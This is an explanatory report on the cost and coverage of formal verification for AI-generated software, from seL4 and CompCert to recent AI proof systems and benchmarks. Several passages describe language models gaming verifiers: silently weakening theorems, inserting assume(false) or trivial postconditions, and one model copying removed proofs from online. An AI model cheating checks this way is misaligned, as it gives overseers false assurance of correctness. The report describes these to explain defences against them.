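# Formal verification of AI-generated software: what it costs and which components it can cover

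## What does it mean to prove that a program is correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written statement of what it should do, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Engineers use it alongside testing, which runs the program on one input at a time and compares each result with the expected one. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, so even an enormous test suite leaves nearly all of them untried. A proof covers every input at once, much as a proof in algebra covers every number.

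For decades, proving a program correct took so much skilled labour that it made sense only for a few small, critical programs. AI systems now write code faster than people can review it, and they also write proofs. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) describes how a coding agent can produce a large change while its reviewer is still reading the previous one, and how the same agent writes the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes. Proofs that need less labour might make verification normal for generated software, or they might be worthwhile only for selected parts of a system. Judging this requires knowing what a proof about a program establishes.

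### Code, specification, proof and checker

A verification has four parts. The code is the program that will run. The formal specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the program must do or must never do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification for every allowed input. The proof checker is a program that checks those steps and accepts or rejects the proof.

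Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. Programs that search for proofs therefore rely on heuristics and tend to grow large. A checker only confirms that each step of a proof is permitted by one of a small number of logical rules. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, a paper about running programs from untrusted providers, explains that the recipient does not have to trust whoever supplied the proof, but that a bug in the checker becomes a security hole. It therefore recommends keeping the checker small, simple and readable.

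A proof can come from an expert, an adversary or an unreliable language model, because the proof checker rejects it if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason, since a model that hallucinates has to try again.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains two ways to build a checker that deserves this trust. A system that meets the de Bruijn criterion stores the complete low-level proof, so a sceptic can write a separate checker and run it on that proof. The LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s when computers had too little memory to store whole proofs, does not store the proof. Only a small kernel can create theorems, and it does so only by applying logical rules to axioms or earlier theorems. Because there is no stored proof to check, the sceptic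 has to trust the kernel. Neither design requires trust in the long script that the human or AI wrote.

Whoever writes the proof must not be able to change the statement being proved. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher's account of working with an AI agent, warns that language models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The reference manual of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through Lean's kernel, and confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the file. Kleppmann slightly overstates the case in describing the checker as itself verified, since Lean's manual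 still lists the kernel's implementation among the things a user has to trust.

### A worked example: taking items out of stock

Suppose a shop's software has to withdraw n items from stock. Here is a function for it in the notation of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Withdraw(stock: int, n: int) returns (ok: bool, left: int)
  requires 0 <= stock && 0 < n
  ensures 0 <= left
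  ensures n <= stock ==> ok && left == stock - n
  ensures n > stock ==> !ok && left == stock
{
  if n <= stock {
    return true, stock - n;
  }
  return false, stock;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the part of the specification that must hold before the call. Here, the stock must not be negative and the customer must want at least one item. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the function returns. The arrow `==>` means "implies", and `!ok` means that the request failed. Together, the postconditions mean that the stock never drops below zero, that the request succeeds and removes exactly n items if there are enough, and that it otherwise fails and leaves the stock unchanged.

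The Dafny tutorial divides the duties between a method and its caller. The caller must establish the precondition, which the method's body may then assume. The body must establish the postconditions on every call, at every point where it can return, so that the caller can rely on them. When Dafny checks a caller, it uses only the method's annotations, not its body, so it can verify a large program one method at a time.

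Now take a body with a mistake in it:

```
  if stock > 0 {
    return true, stock - n;
  }
  return false, stock;
```

The programmer has checked that the stock isn't empty, but not that it holds enough items for the withdrawal. Three reasonable tests miss this error: withdrawing 3 items from 10 leaves 7, withdrawing 5 from 5 leaves 0, and withdrawing 1 from an empty stock fails, as it should.

The verifier does not run the function at all. It follows each path from the start of the body to a return, collects everything that must be true along that path, and writes down a formula that has to hold for all values. Such a formula is a proof obligation. For the return inside the `if`, together with the postcondition `0 <= left`, the obligation is:

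*0 ≤ stock and 0 < n and 0 < stock, therefore 0 ≤ stock − n*

Dafny passes this obligation to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about such things as numbers and arrays can be satisfied. The solver searches for a counterexample, meaning values that make everything before "therefore" true and the conclusion false. A stock of 2 and a request for 3 are a counterexample, since the function would report success and leave −1 items. The obligation fails, so Dafny rejects the program. The postcondition for oversized requests fails on the same values. In the correct version, this path includes the condition n ≤ stock, which implies 0 ≤ stock − n, so there is no counterexample.

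All of this depends on the specification describing what we want. If `0 <= left` were the only postcondition, a function that refused every customer would pass verification. Eisele makes the same point about a similar inventory rule.

### Three families of tools

Dafny is an automated verifier, a tool that turns annotated code into logical queries and passes them to a solver. Other automated verifiers include Verus, for the Rust language, and SPARK, for a subset of Ada. The Dafny manual compares the verifier to a type checker, whose errors the programmer resolves by changing the code or the annotations. People still have to write the specification and then supply hints.

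Most of the hints are for loops. Dafny's developers give the example of a method that finds the whole-number square root of N by starting with r = 0 and adding 1 while (r+1)² ≤ N. The postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r+1)². The code and specification are both correct, but Dafny cannot verify the method without an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop, because a verifier cannot step through a loop that may run any number of times. Here r² ≤ N is enough. It holds at the start because 0 ≤ N, and each round preserves it because the loop continues only when (r+1)² ≤ N. When the loop stops, its condition is false, so N < (r+1)², which is the other half of the postcondition.

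That line is short, but somebody has to think of it. Worse, a rejection alone doesn't show whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or the solver needs help. The method does scale, but it takes time. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) spent four years building a new authorization engine in Dafny, for a service that handles a billion calls per second, and deployed it in 2024.

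Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, require more work from the user. The user writes out the argument, and the tool checks each step and automates some of the routine parts. This lets the user state and prove properties far beyond what a solver can handle alone. Kleppmann puts the required skill at PhD level. For seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers proved it correct in Isabelle, he calculates that the proof took half a person-day per line of code.

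Model checkers, by contrast, examine a design. The stock function shows why this is useful. Dafny is a sequential language, and the proof above covers one call at a time. If one item is left and two customers order it at the same moment, both calls in Eisele's Java version of the problem read a stock of 1, pass the check, and subtract. The stock ends at −1, even though each subtraction was correct.

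To check a design, an engineer describes it as a set of states and possible steps in a specification language such as Leslie Lamport's TLA+. The model checker TLC then explores every state the design can reach in a chosen configuration, such as two callers and one item, under every order of events. It checks safety properties, which state what must never happen, such as losing saved data, and liveness properties, which state what must eventually happen, such as a reply to each request. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that TLC found a data-loss bug in the design of Amazon's DynamoDB database. The shortest sequence that exposed the bug had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed it.

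The effort is modest by comparison. Newcombe and colleagues found that engineers got useful results from TLA+ after two to three weeks. But *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with the method once it spread beyond the initial teams, and that AWS turned to P, a language closer to ordinary programming. Perhaps the early users were keener than those who came later.

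Newcombe and colleagues say they do not know whether the running code matches the design they checked. AWS has since built a tool, PObserve, that compares the logs of running systems with the P model. This helps, but logs only cover what has already happened. A model checker's result also holds only for the configuration it explored, and extending it to any number of callers requires a further argument.

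### Verified to do what?

A buyer or reviewer learns almost nothing from the word "verified" alone. According to Dafny's *Specifications* chapter, a method with no `ensures` clause gets the default postcondition `true`, which every possible result satisfies. Dafny will therefore verify the faulty stock function if its postconditions are removed. The proof would then establish that the function finishes without a run-time error, but nothing about the stock.

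It helps to think of the properties as a ladder, from weak to strong.

| Property | What a proof of it rules out | What the shop's software could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | Stopping on an error such as division by zero | Return the wrong count |
| Memory safety | Reading or writing memory it should not | Deduct items from the wrong product |
| A stated invariant | Breaking one named rule, such as "stock is never negative" | Refuse every order |
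| Functional correctness | Any result that differs from the specification, for every allowed input | Sell the last item twice when two calls overlap |
| Behaviour of a whole system | Breaking a stated rule when all the parts run together | Fail in a way the model leaves out, such as collapse under heavy load |

Memory safety and freedom from crashes overlap, since the same mistake can violate either one. An out-of-range array index in Java crashes the program but leaves memory safe, while in C it may read adjacent memory without reporting an error. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, the company behind SPARK, covers both problems at a level called Silver, the absence of run-time errors, though Silver excludes running out of memory. Gold adds key integrity properties, such as invariants on critical data, and Platinum is full functional correctness. Engineers run the tool with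 the same settings for Silver and Gold, so only the properties they try to prove differ. AdaCore recommends Silver as the default for critical software and Gold for a subset of it. Because of the cost, it reserves Platinum for the parts with the strictest safety or security requirements.

A proof of functional correctness usually establishes weaker properties too. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, null pointer errors and memory leaks among the faults that the kernel's correctness proof rules out. But a whole system can become unusable even when every component follows its specification. Newcombe and colleagues describe a server that slows down briefly, so its clients time out and retry, which adds load and slows it further. In 2015 they knew of no feasible way to model such behaviour so that tools could predict it, and ten years later Brooker and Desai still describe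 the available techniques as being at an early stage.

Every proof depends on things that must be right for its guarantee to hold but are not themselves proved. Engineers call these the trusted computing base. *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for the seL4 kernel. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that behaves as the model predicts, the consistency of the logic, and the prover. The developers worry least about the logic and the prover. An automated verifier adds more software to trust, because its solver is a large program, and the seL4 team rates the assurance from Z3, the solver Dafny uses, below that from Isabelle. For `Withdraw`, the trusted computing base would include Dafny's verifier, Z3, the compiler that turns the verified text into Java or C#, and the shop's computer. A fault in any of these could still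 put the stock below zero.

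## What did verified software cost when people wrote the proofs?

Two projects provide the baseline for judging what AI changes. One is seL4, an operating system kernel that a team in Sydney finished proving correct in 2009. The other is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French research institute INRIA developed in the same years. People usually quote the figure for seL4, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That figure comes from the original paper and includes both the proof and the tools that the team had to build first.

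### The seL4 kernel

A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that their kernel is functionally correct, meaning its C code can do only what its specification allows.

The team wrote the proof in two stages, using two specifications of the kernel. The abstract specification describes the effect of each system call, but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype written in Haskell, includes all the data structures and algorithms. The team first proved that the executable specification never does anything the abstract one forbids. They then proved that the C code never does anything the executable specification forbids, so the C code also conforms to the abstract specification.

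Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the prototype | 2.2 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving the executable specification against the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving the C code against the executable specification | 3 |
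| Total | 22.7 |

The specifications took the least time. The two proofs took five times as long as the kernel, and the tools took nearly as long as the proofs, although a second project could reuse the tools.

Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote both papers, complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that other researchers keep quoting the wrong numbers. The proof of seL4 itself took 11 person-years, and people wrote 165,000 lines of it by hand. Using that figure for effort reduces Kleppmann's half a person-day per line of code to a little over a quarter of a person-day. Heiser's figure is fairer for a team that already has good tools, but a team starting in a new area would also have to build the tools.

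Proving the C code correct also exposed 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had found before the proof began in earnest. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Later proofs about the same kernel took much less work. To show that programs cannot change data without permission, the team reasoned about the short abstract specification and used the existing proof to extend the result to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, which they estimate is a tenth of what a direct proof about the C code would have needed.

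### The CompCert compiler

A proof about source code is worth much less if the compiler then translates the code wrongly. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy describes a compiler from a large subset of C to the assembly language of PowerPC processors, with a proof in Coq that it preserves the meaning of programs. For a source program S, the compiled program C and any behaviour B that is not an error, the theorem is:

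*if S runs with behaviour B, then C runs with behaviour B*

A program's behaviour here means its sequence of inputs and outputs and whether it terminates. The theorem does not cover programs that make errors such as reading past the end of an array. It also still holds if the compiler reports that it cannot compile a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would therefore count as verified, so he relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert is useful.

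The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Of those lines, 14% are the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the languages involved, and the remaining 76% are the proof.

CompCert took less work to verify than seL4, partly because a compiler is easy to divide into parts that can be proved separately. Each of CompCert's 14 passes makes one change to the program and has its own proof, and if every pass is correct, so is the whole compiler. Leroy also wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, so he could reason about the code directly, whereas the seL4 team first needed a mathematical description of C.

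He saved more work by checking some results instead of proving the method that produced them. One pass of the compiler has to fit a program's variables into the processor's few registers, and the best-known methods for this are hard to prove correct. CompCert uses one of these methods without a proof, then checks the result with a small program that has been proved correct. The checker stops the compilation if two variables needed at the same time were given the same register.

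The proof did not cover CompCert's parser, assembler or linker, and testers later found bugs in unproved parts of the compiler. CompCert has since grown, and *The structure of CompCert*, from AbsInt, the company that sells it, puts the proof at 100,000 lines and six person-years of work.

### The price of a line

In 2014, Klein and colleagues estimated that seL4 cost $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million for 22.7 person-years of work. At the same rate of roughly $140,000 per person-year, CompCert's first three person-years would have cost about $420,000. Heiser's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) describes the seL4 figure as excluding the tools, but the 22.7 person-years include them. The seL4 team expected a second kernel built with the same methods to take eight person-years, or $127 per line.

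Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares the kernel's cost with that of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, whose levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. The industry's rule of thumb for EAL6 is $1,000 a line. (The 2009 paper gives $10,000, a typo the team later corrected.) The group says this would come to about $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. Even EAL7 does not require a formal proof that the code matches its design, so on these figures seL4 offered more assurance than EAL6 for less than half the cost.

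That comparison probably makes seL4 look cheaper than it should. Heiser (2023), in *Verification and seL4*, traces the rule of thumb to Green Hills, a company with its own high-assurance kernel, and notes that the rule covers evaluation and certification as well as design and coding. The seL4 figure covers only building the kernel and proving it. One vendor's estimate is also weak evidence for an industry-wide price.

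A standard estimating tool puts a conventionally engineered kernel of seL4's size at four person-years, or about $64 a line at the seL4 team's rate. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes the verified kernel as about five times as expensive as good conventional engineering. But the team wrote seL4's code in 2.2 person-years, and the whole project cost ten times as much as writing the code.

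### Why the proof grows faster than the code

Researchers often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. The figures below are Heiser's, except CompCert's, which are calculated from Leroy's percentages. Sizes are in thousands of lines.

| System | Tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, a kernel | Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
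| CertiKOS, a kernel | Coq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
| SeKVM, which runs virtual machines | Coq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6 |
| CompCert, a compiler | Coq | 5.9 | 4.2 | 32 | 5 |
| Ironclad, a set of secure applications | Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 5 |

Heiser calls the ratio meaningless because it ignores how much each specification requires, so it doesn't show that the projects at the bottom were four times as efficient as seL4. His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the result has the right length and is in order, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the result to come from the input rules this out, but the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. To exclude that too, the specification must require each number to appear as often in the result as in the input. Each condition makes the proof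 longer, even though the code stays the same.

In a large system, most of the extra work comes from invariants. seL4 keeps the programs waiting to run in a linked list, and one invariant is that all its links point to the right places. The team had to prove this for the functions that edit the list, and then show that no other pointer operation in the kernel could break it. Because each operation has to be considered against each invariant, a system with 10 of each has 100 combinations, and one with 20 of each has 400. The team proved over 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage.

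Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the length of real proofs grew with the square of the size of the statements they proved. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* compared the two for individual theorems, 15,018 of them according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

Klein and colleagues combine this square law, in which proof size grows with the square of specification size, with two other findings from seL4, that specification size grows in proportion to code size and that effort grows in proportion to proof size. Together these suggest that twice as much code needs about four times as much work. The estimate is rough, because the three studies measured slightly different things and the square law fits well only after the researchers discount definitions that a proof never uses. When others tested the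 law on a whole archive of Isabelle proofs, it held for about 50 of some 200 entries, although software proofs were prominent among those.

If the law holds even roughly, dividing a system into parts saves a lot of effort. If verifying a specification of size S takes S² units of effort, verifying k equal, independent parts takes k × (S/k)² = S²/k, so ten parts would take a tenth as much effort as the whole. Real savings are smaller, because each part needs its own specification and someone has to prove that the parts fit together. CompCert's passes come close to this ideal, but seL4 does not, because its designers had already moved everything separable out of the kernel and what remained was closely interconnected.

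### Who paid, and why

The Australian government funded NICTA, the research centre where the seL4 team worked, and France's national research agency gave CompCert a grant. Most organisations that later used or commissioned verified software had components where a single bug could be very expensive, or that huge numbers of people depended on.

Kernels fit both descriptions. The US defence research agency DARPA used the seL4 kernel in a programme to protect military vehicles, including an autonomous Boeing helicopter, from cyberattack.

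In avionics, verification could also replace other expensive work. Leroy explains that makers of safety-critical software often switch off compiler optimisations, which slows the program, and have people review the resulting assembly code by hand, which takes time. In his tests, CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, and only 12% slower than code from GCC's second optimisation level. A proved compiler therefore offers these makers speed they would otherwise give up. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer New Generation* describes CompCert's approval for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft and includes lower certification costs among the selling points. Airbus started much earlier. In a 2020 mailing-list post, Gernot Heiser credits it with at least 30 years of pioneering formal verification in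 avionics.

Cryptographic bugs are dangerous because they can go unnoticed. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work on software that produces short cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. The software is part of a project run by the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. One wrong multiplication in it could invalidate every proof it issues, and tests that look for crashes would not catch the error.

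Cloud companies can spread the cost of verification over many uses. AWS spent four years on its verified authorization engine, but the engine handles a billion calls per second, so the cost per call is negligible.

### Why most developers did without

Kleppmann argues that for most software, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs needed to remove them. Developers also had a weak incentive to pay for proofs, because their users bore much of the cost of the bugs. Companies that wanted a proof had few people to hire. Kleppmann's admittedly wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world could write one.

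The people who wrote the proofs also could not say in advance what verified software would cost. Klein and colleagues wanted project leaders to be able to quote a price and commit to a delivery date, so they tested whether a standard measure of a program's requirements would help. It predicted the size of seL4's code poorly. The formal specification was a much better guide, but a team has to write it before using it to make an estimate.

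Usually nobody had written a precise specification of the software beforehand. C has had an international standard since 1990, but the CompCert team still had to begin by working out a realistic mathematical definition of the language, team member Sandrine Blazy recalled in an interview with ETAPS, a European software conference. Most business software has nothing as precise as the C standard. The seL4 team needed only about four person-months to write their abstract specification, but they were also designing the kernel and could decide what it should do as they went.

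Proofs also made software slow to change. One improvement to seL4's message passing changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to re-verify.

The seL4 group tried to reduce the effort of verification without AI. They designed Cogent, a restricted programming language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C faithfully translates the source, so people only have to reason about the simpler Cogent program. Verifying two functions of a file system took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The two functions totaled only 500 lines, and Heiser warned against reading too much into the result. But he was confident in 2016 that within a few years verified software would cost no more than ordinary software. At the end of 2025, Kleppmann still described formal verification as a fringe pursuit.

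## How does an AI system write code together with its proof?

Much like a person, an AI system proves a program by writing a draft, running the verifier, reading the error messages and trying again. Since the verifier rejects bad drafts, the system can risk many failed attempts, and its success depends heavily on what it learns from each one.

### From request to accepted proof

In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) take a practice problem through every stage with a system called LeetProof. The plain-English request is for a function that checks whether a list of numbers is an ascending list that has been rotated, such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2.

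A language model first turns the request into a formal specification. It defines a drop as a place where the next number is smaller, treating the first number as the one after the last. A rotated ascending list has at most one drop, in this case from 5 to 1. The postcondition requires the function to return true if the list has at most one drop and false otherwise.

It is easy to write only half of the specification, which is that the list has at most one drop if the function returns true. A function that always returned false would then pass. LeetProof catches this mistake before the model writes any code. The model supplies about ten example inputs with their correct answers, and the system searches for a wrong answer that the specification also accepts. For the list 1, 2, 3, it finds that "false" would pass, so the model has to revise the specification.

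Next the model writes the program, which goes through the list, adds 1 to a counter at each drop, and returns true if the counter ends at 0 or 1. LeetProof runs the program on random inputs, since testing is an easy way to find ordinary bugs.

The loop also needs invariants. The main one is that after i steps, the counter equals the number of drops in the first i positions. An invariant can fail because it is false or because it is too weak. Suppose the model proposes that the counter never exceeds n, the length of the list. This is true in every run, but the verifier can use only the invariants, so it must allow for a counter that has already reached n with one step left. One more drop would then push the counter past n. The verifier can prove that the counter never exceeds i, because each step raises i by 1 and the counter by at most 1.

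In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) test loop invariants before attempting a proof. They run a Python version of the program on random inputs to find false invariants. They then slightly alter the recorded states to find invariants that a single pass through the loop can break.

The verifier now generates the proof obligations. In LeetProof, a solver proves as many as it can, and an AI prover works on the rest in Lean. One obligation is left over in this example because the formal specification requires any two drops to be at the same position, whereas the code counts drops. The prover has to show that a count of at most 1 satisfies that requirement.

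If the verifier rejects the file, the system puts the file and the error messages into the next prompt. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the simplest version of this loop, which stops at the first accepted file or, for most tasks, after five attempts. (Vericoding is their name for generating verified code from a formal specification.)

Verifier error messages help more than extra attempts. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, gave GPT-5.5 the code and specification for 200 problems and asked for proofs. The model solved 20.5% of the problems with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair using error messages. The gains from repair shrank from 7 points in the second round to 1.5 in the tenth. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, saw a larger jump on a very small set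 of 11 problems. GPT-OSS 120B, a model anyone can download, went from solving none of them to solving 9 once it received function signatures and verifier errors.

The system also has to check for cheating before it accepts a proof. A model can insert `assume(false)`, from which any statement follows, or replace a postcondition with `true`. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, require the theorem and the generated Lean code around it to match the original byte for byte. They allow the proof to use only Lean's three standard axioms, and in their main experiment they rechecked every accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project.

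A model can also cheat by finding the proof online. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to rebuild proofs they had removed from public projects. In 11 attempts, the model downloaded the original project and copied the proofs. The researchers discarded those results and cut off its internet access.

A person can still step in at several points. Wesselink and colleagues start from published algorithms, which Claude turns into pseudocode and a contract of preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews both. The system then locks the contract and every definition it depends on, because weakening a definition would weaken the contract without changing its text. Claude does most of the remaining work, but a person redirects it when its approach isn't making progress, for example by telling it to look for a missing fact that several failed proof obligations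 share.

They tried this on 37 algorithms, and many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. One verified algorithm, the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, checks whether a network stays connected after losing any two nodes.

### Writing code to suit the proof

A system that writes both the code and the proof can choose code that is easy to prove. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this freedom helps, using software from 43 real repositories adapted into Lean projects with fixed specifications. In one test, agents wrote the code and its proofs, and in the other they had to prove existing code correct.

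In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one of its own. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. The new code was correct but less efficient, so the replacement may not be worthwhile for a component that has to be fast.

Overall, though, only the strongest agent gained from writing its own code, and only slightly. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting completed 27 repositories when it wrote the code and 25 when it didn't. The other three configurations together completed 12 when they wrote the code and 18 when they didn't. Changing a function can break proofs elsewhere in the repository, and weaker agents often failed to keep the code and proofs consistent. The agents also rarely changed their code when a proof got stuck. They settled on the code in the first half of the run and then kept adding to the proof, although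 simplifying the code might have helped more.

But most software already exists, and its owners may not want an AI system to rewrite it. Rust-Prover, a tool by Serbanuta and colleagues, translates existing Rust code into Lean. It turns loops into recursive functions and arithmetic overflows into explicit failures that the proof has to rule out.

In one example, a program reverses the digits of an integer by moving one digit at a time from the input to the result. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant that appending the remaining digits in reverse order to the current result always gives the expected answer. The proof took about two minutes, three official checks and 150 lines of Lean.

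Existing code may also be wrong, in which case no proof exists, so an agent using Rust-Prover can return a theorem unproved and explain why it believes the theorem is false. The translation becomes part of the trusted computing base. To test it, Serbanuta and colleagues ran the Rust and Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences.

### Dividing a large proof

Because a verifier can check functions one at a time, a system can split a program among several agents. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses seven agents, including a planner that divides the problem into components, one that writes the components' specifications, one that writes the code, and a prover that runs the repair loop. All seven use the same model, so they differ in their instructions and inputs rather than in ability.

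Agents can also work in parallel. Serbanuta and colleagues ran three at a time on 1,325 separate theorems and finished in about 35 hours. In *WybeCoder* (2026), 16 agents instead work on the same problem, with up to 32 turns each, and the problem counts as solved if any of them succeeds. With GPT-5, this approach solved 53.8% of a set of problems adapted from CLEVER, a Lean benchmark.

Using cheaper models for routine proofs saves money. A strong model could plan the proof and leave the simple steps to a cheap one, but this requires a good plan at the start. Serbanuta and colleagues avoided that requirement by having GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, try every theorem first. Luna proved 1,146, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, although some of Luna's sessions had no recorded cost. Nobody had to predict which theorems would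 be hard, because checking Luna's proofs showed which ones it had failed to prove. This approach was slower, with a median time of 32 minutes per proof instead of about 3.

Splitting a program by function doesn't help when the proof of a single function is the hard part. Silva and colleagues describe a function that checks whether a list is in ascending order and contains no number more than twice. The code is simple, but the original proof uses 17 lemmas (smaller theorems proved along the way), some of which depend on others. An agent starting from scratch has to work out which lemmas it needs before it can prove them.

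This also limits how far agents can work separately. Ye and colleagues found that 80 of the 82 completed repositories in their tests used at least one lemma in the proofs of several specifications. An agent assigned a single specification might miss such a lemma or repeat another agent's proof of it. When GPT-5.5 wrote both the code and the proofs, it proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The specifications it left unproved typically depended on a few shared invariants that it never found.

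Wesselink and colleagues warn that Dafny may reject a complete file even after accepting each of its proof obligations individually, because the solver is sensitive to how the proof is arranged. Their workflow has a separate stage for getting the whole file accepted.

### Training on the verifier's verdict

A verifier can check any number of proofs without human help, so its verdict is a convenient reward for training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if the verifier accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely.

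If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the successes get a weight of +0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the training problems must not be too hard. The specification must also be fixed beforehand, or the model could earn the full reward by proving something trivial.

A simpler method is to collect accepted proofs and train the model to imitate them, but it is hard to find enough of them for Verus. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) reports that only eight open-source systems verified with Verus are available, with under 200,000 lines of code in total. VeruSyn, the paper's solution, uses a model to write the training examples.

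The researchers began with a model trained on about 10,000 small verified programs. It wrote new Rust programs with specifications and proofs, and Verus checked them. The researchers removed duplicates and kept the programs that passed. When the model repaired a failed proof, they kept both versions as an example of debugging. They trained a new model on the results and repeated the process. To stop the programs from becoming too similar, experts wrote nearly 1,000 examples covering the features in the Verus tutorial, and the model wrote thousands of variations on each.

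This produced 6.9 million verified programs. The researchers added 4,557 records of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a successful proof, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on all of this data. They tested it on 560 of the 849 proof tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench, which come from real Rust systems, leaving out the systems they had used for training. The small model solved 49% of the tasks at $0.61 a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54% at $39.24 a task.

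For proofs about real systems, the small model evidently learned most from the records of a stronger model's work. It solved 19% of the tasks before the training, 20% after training on the 6.9 million synthetic programs alone, and 41% after training on the 4,557 records alone. The synthetic programs still helped indirectly, since about 70% of the records were of Claude proving programs from that set.

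The price comparison is also biased toward the small model, because both models could produce up to 600 answers per task, which is an expensive way to use Claude. Silva and colleagues cite a later result in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of VeruSAGE-Bench at an average of $13.65 per task.

### Why the scores range from 7% to 100%

VeriContest, Xie and colleagues' benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, has both the highest and lowest scores. They gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each task. From the plain-English description, it wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. Given both the code and the specification, it found a proof for 13.82%. It completed all three steps for 6.76%.

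Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,007 problems in a slightly different version of the benchmark. Their agents received the code and the specification, and could submit each proof for checking up to 40 times. To see how much the new model mattered, they also tried it on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. The better model helped, but the chance to correct mistakes probably helped more. (Opus 5.5 may also have seen the published Verus proofs during its training.)

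The end-to-end scores come from older models. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, Vempaty and colleagues' seven agents scored 7.79% with Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.5 scored 5.51% in an earlier version of the benchmark. Current models would probably do much better, because proof was the weakest step. Specifications would then be the main obstacle, since GPT-5.5 could not have scored above 57.16% even if every proof had succeeded.

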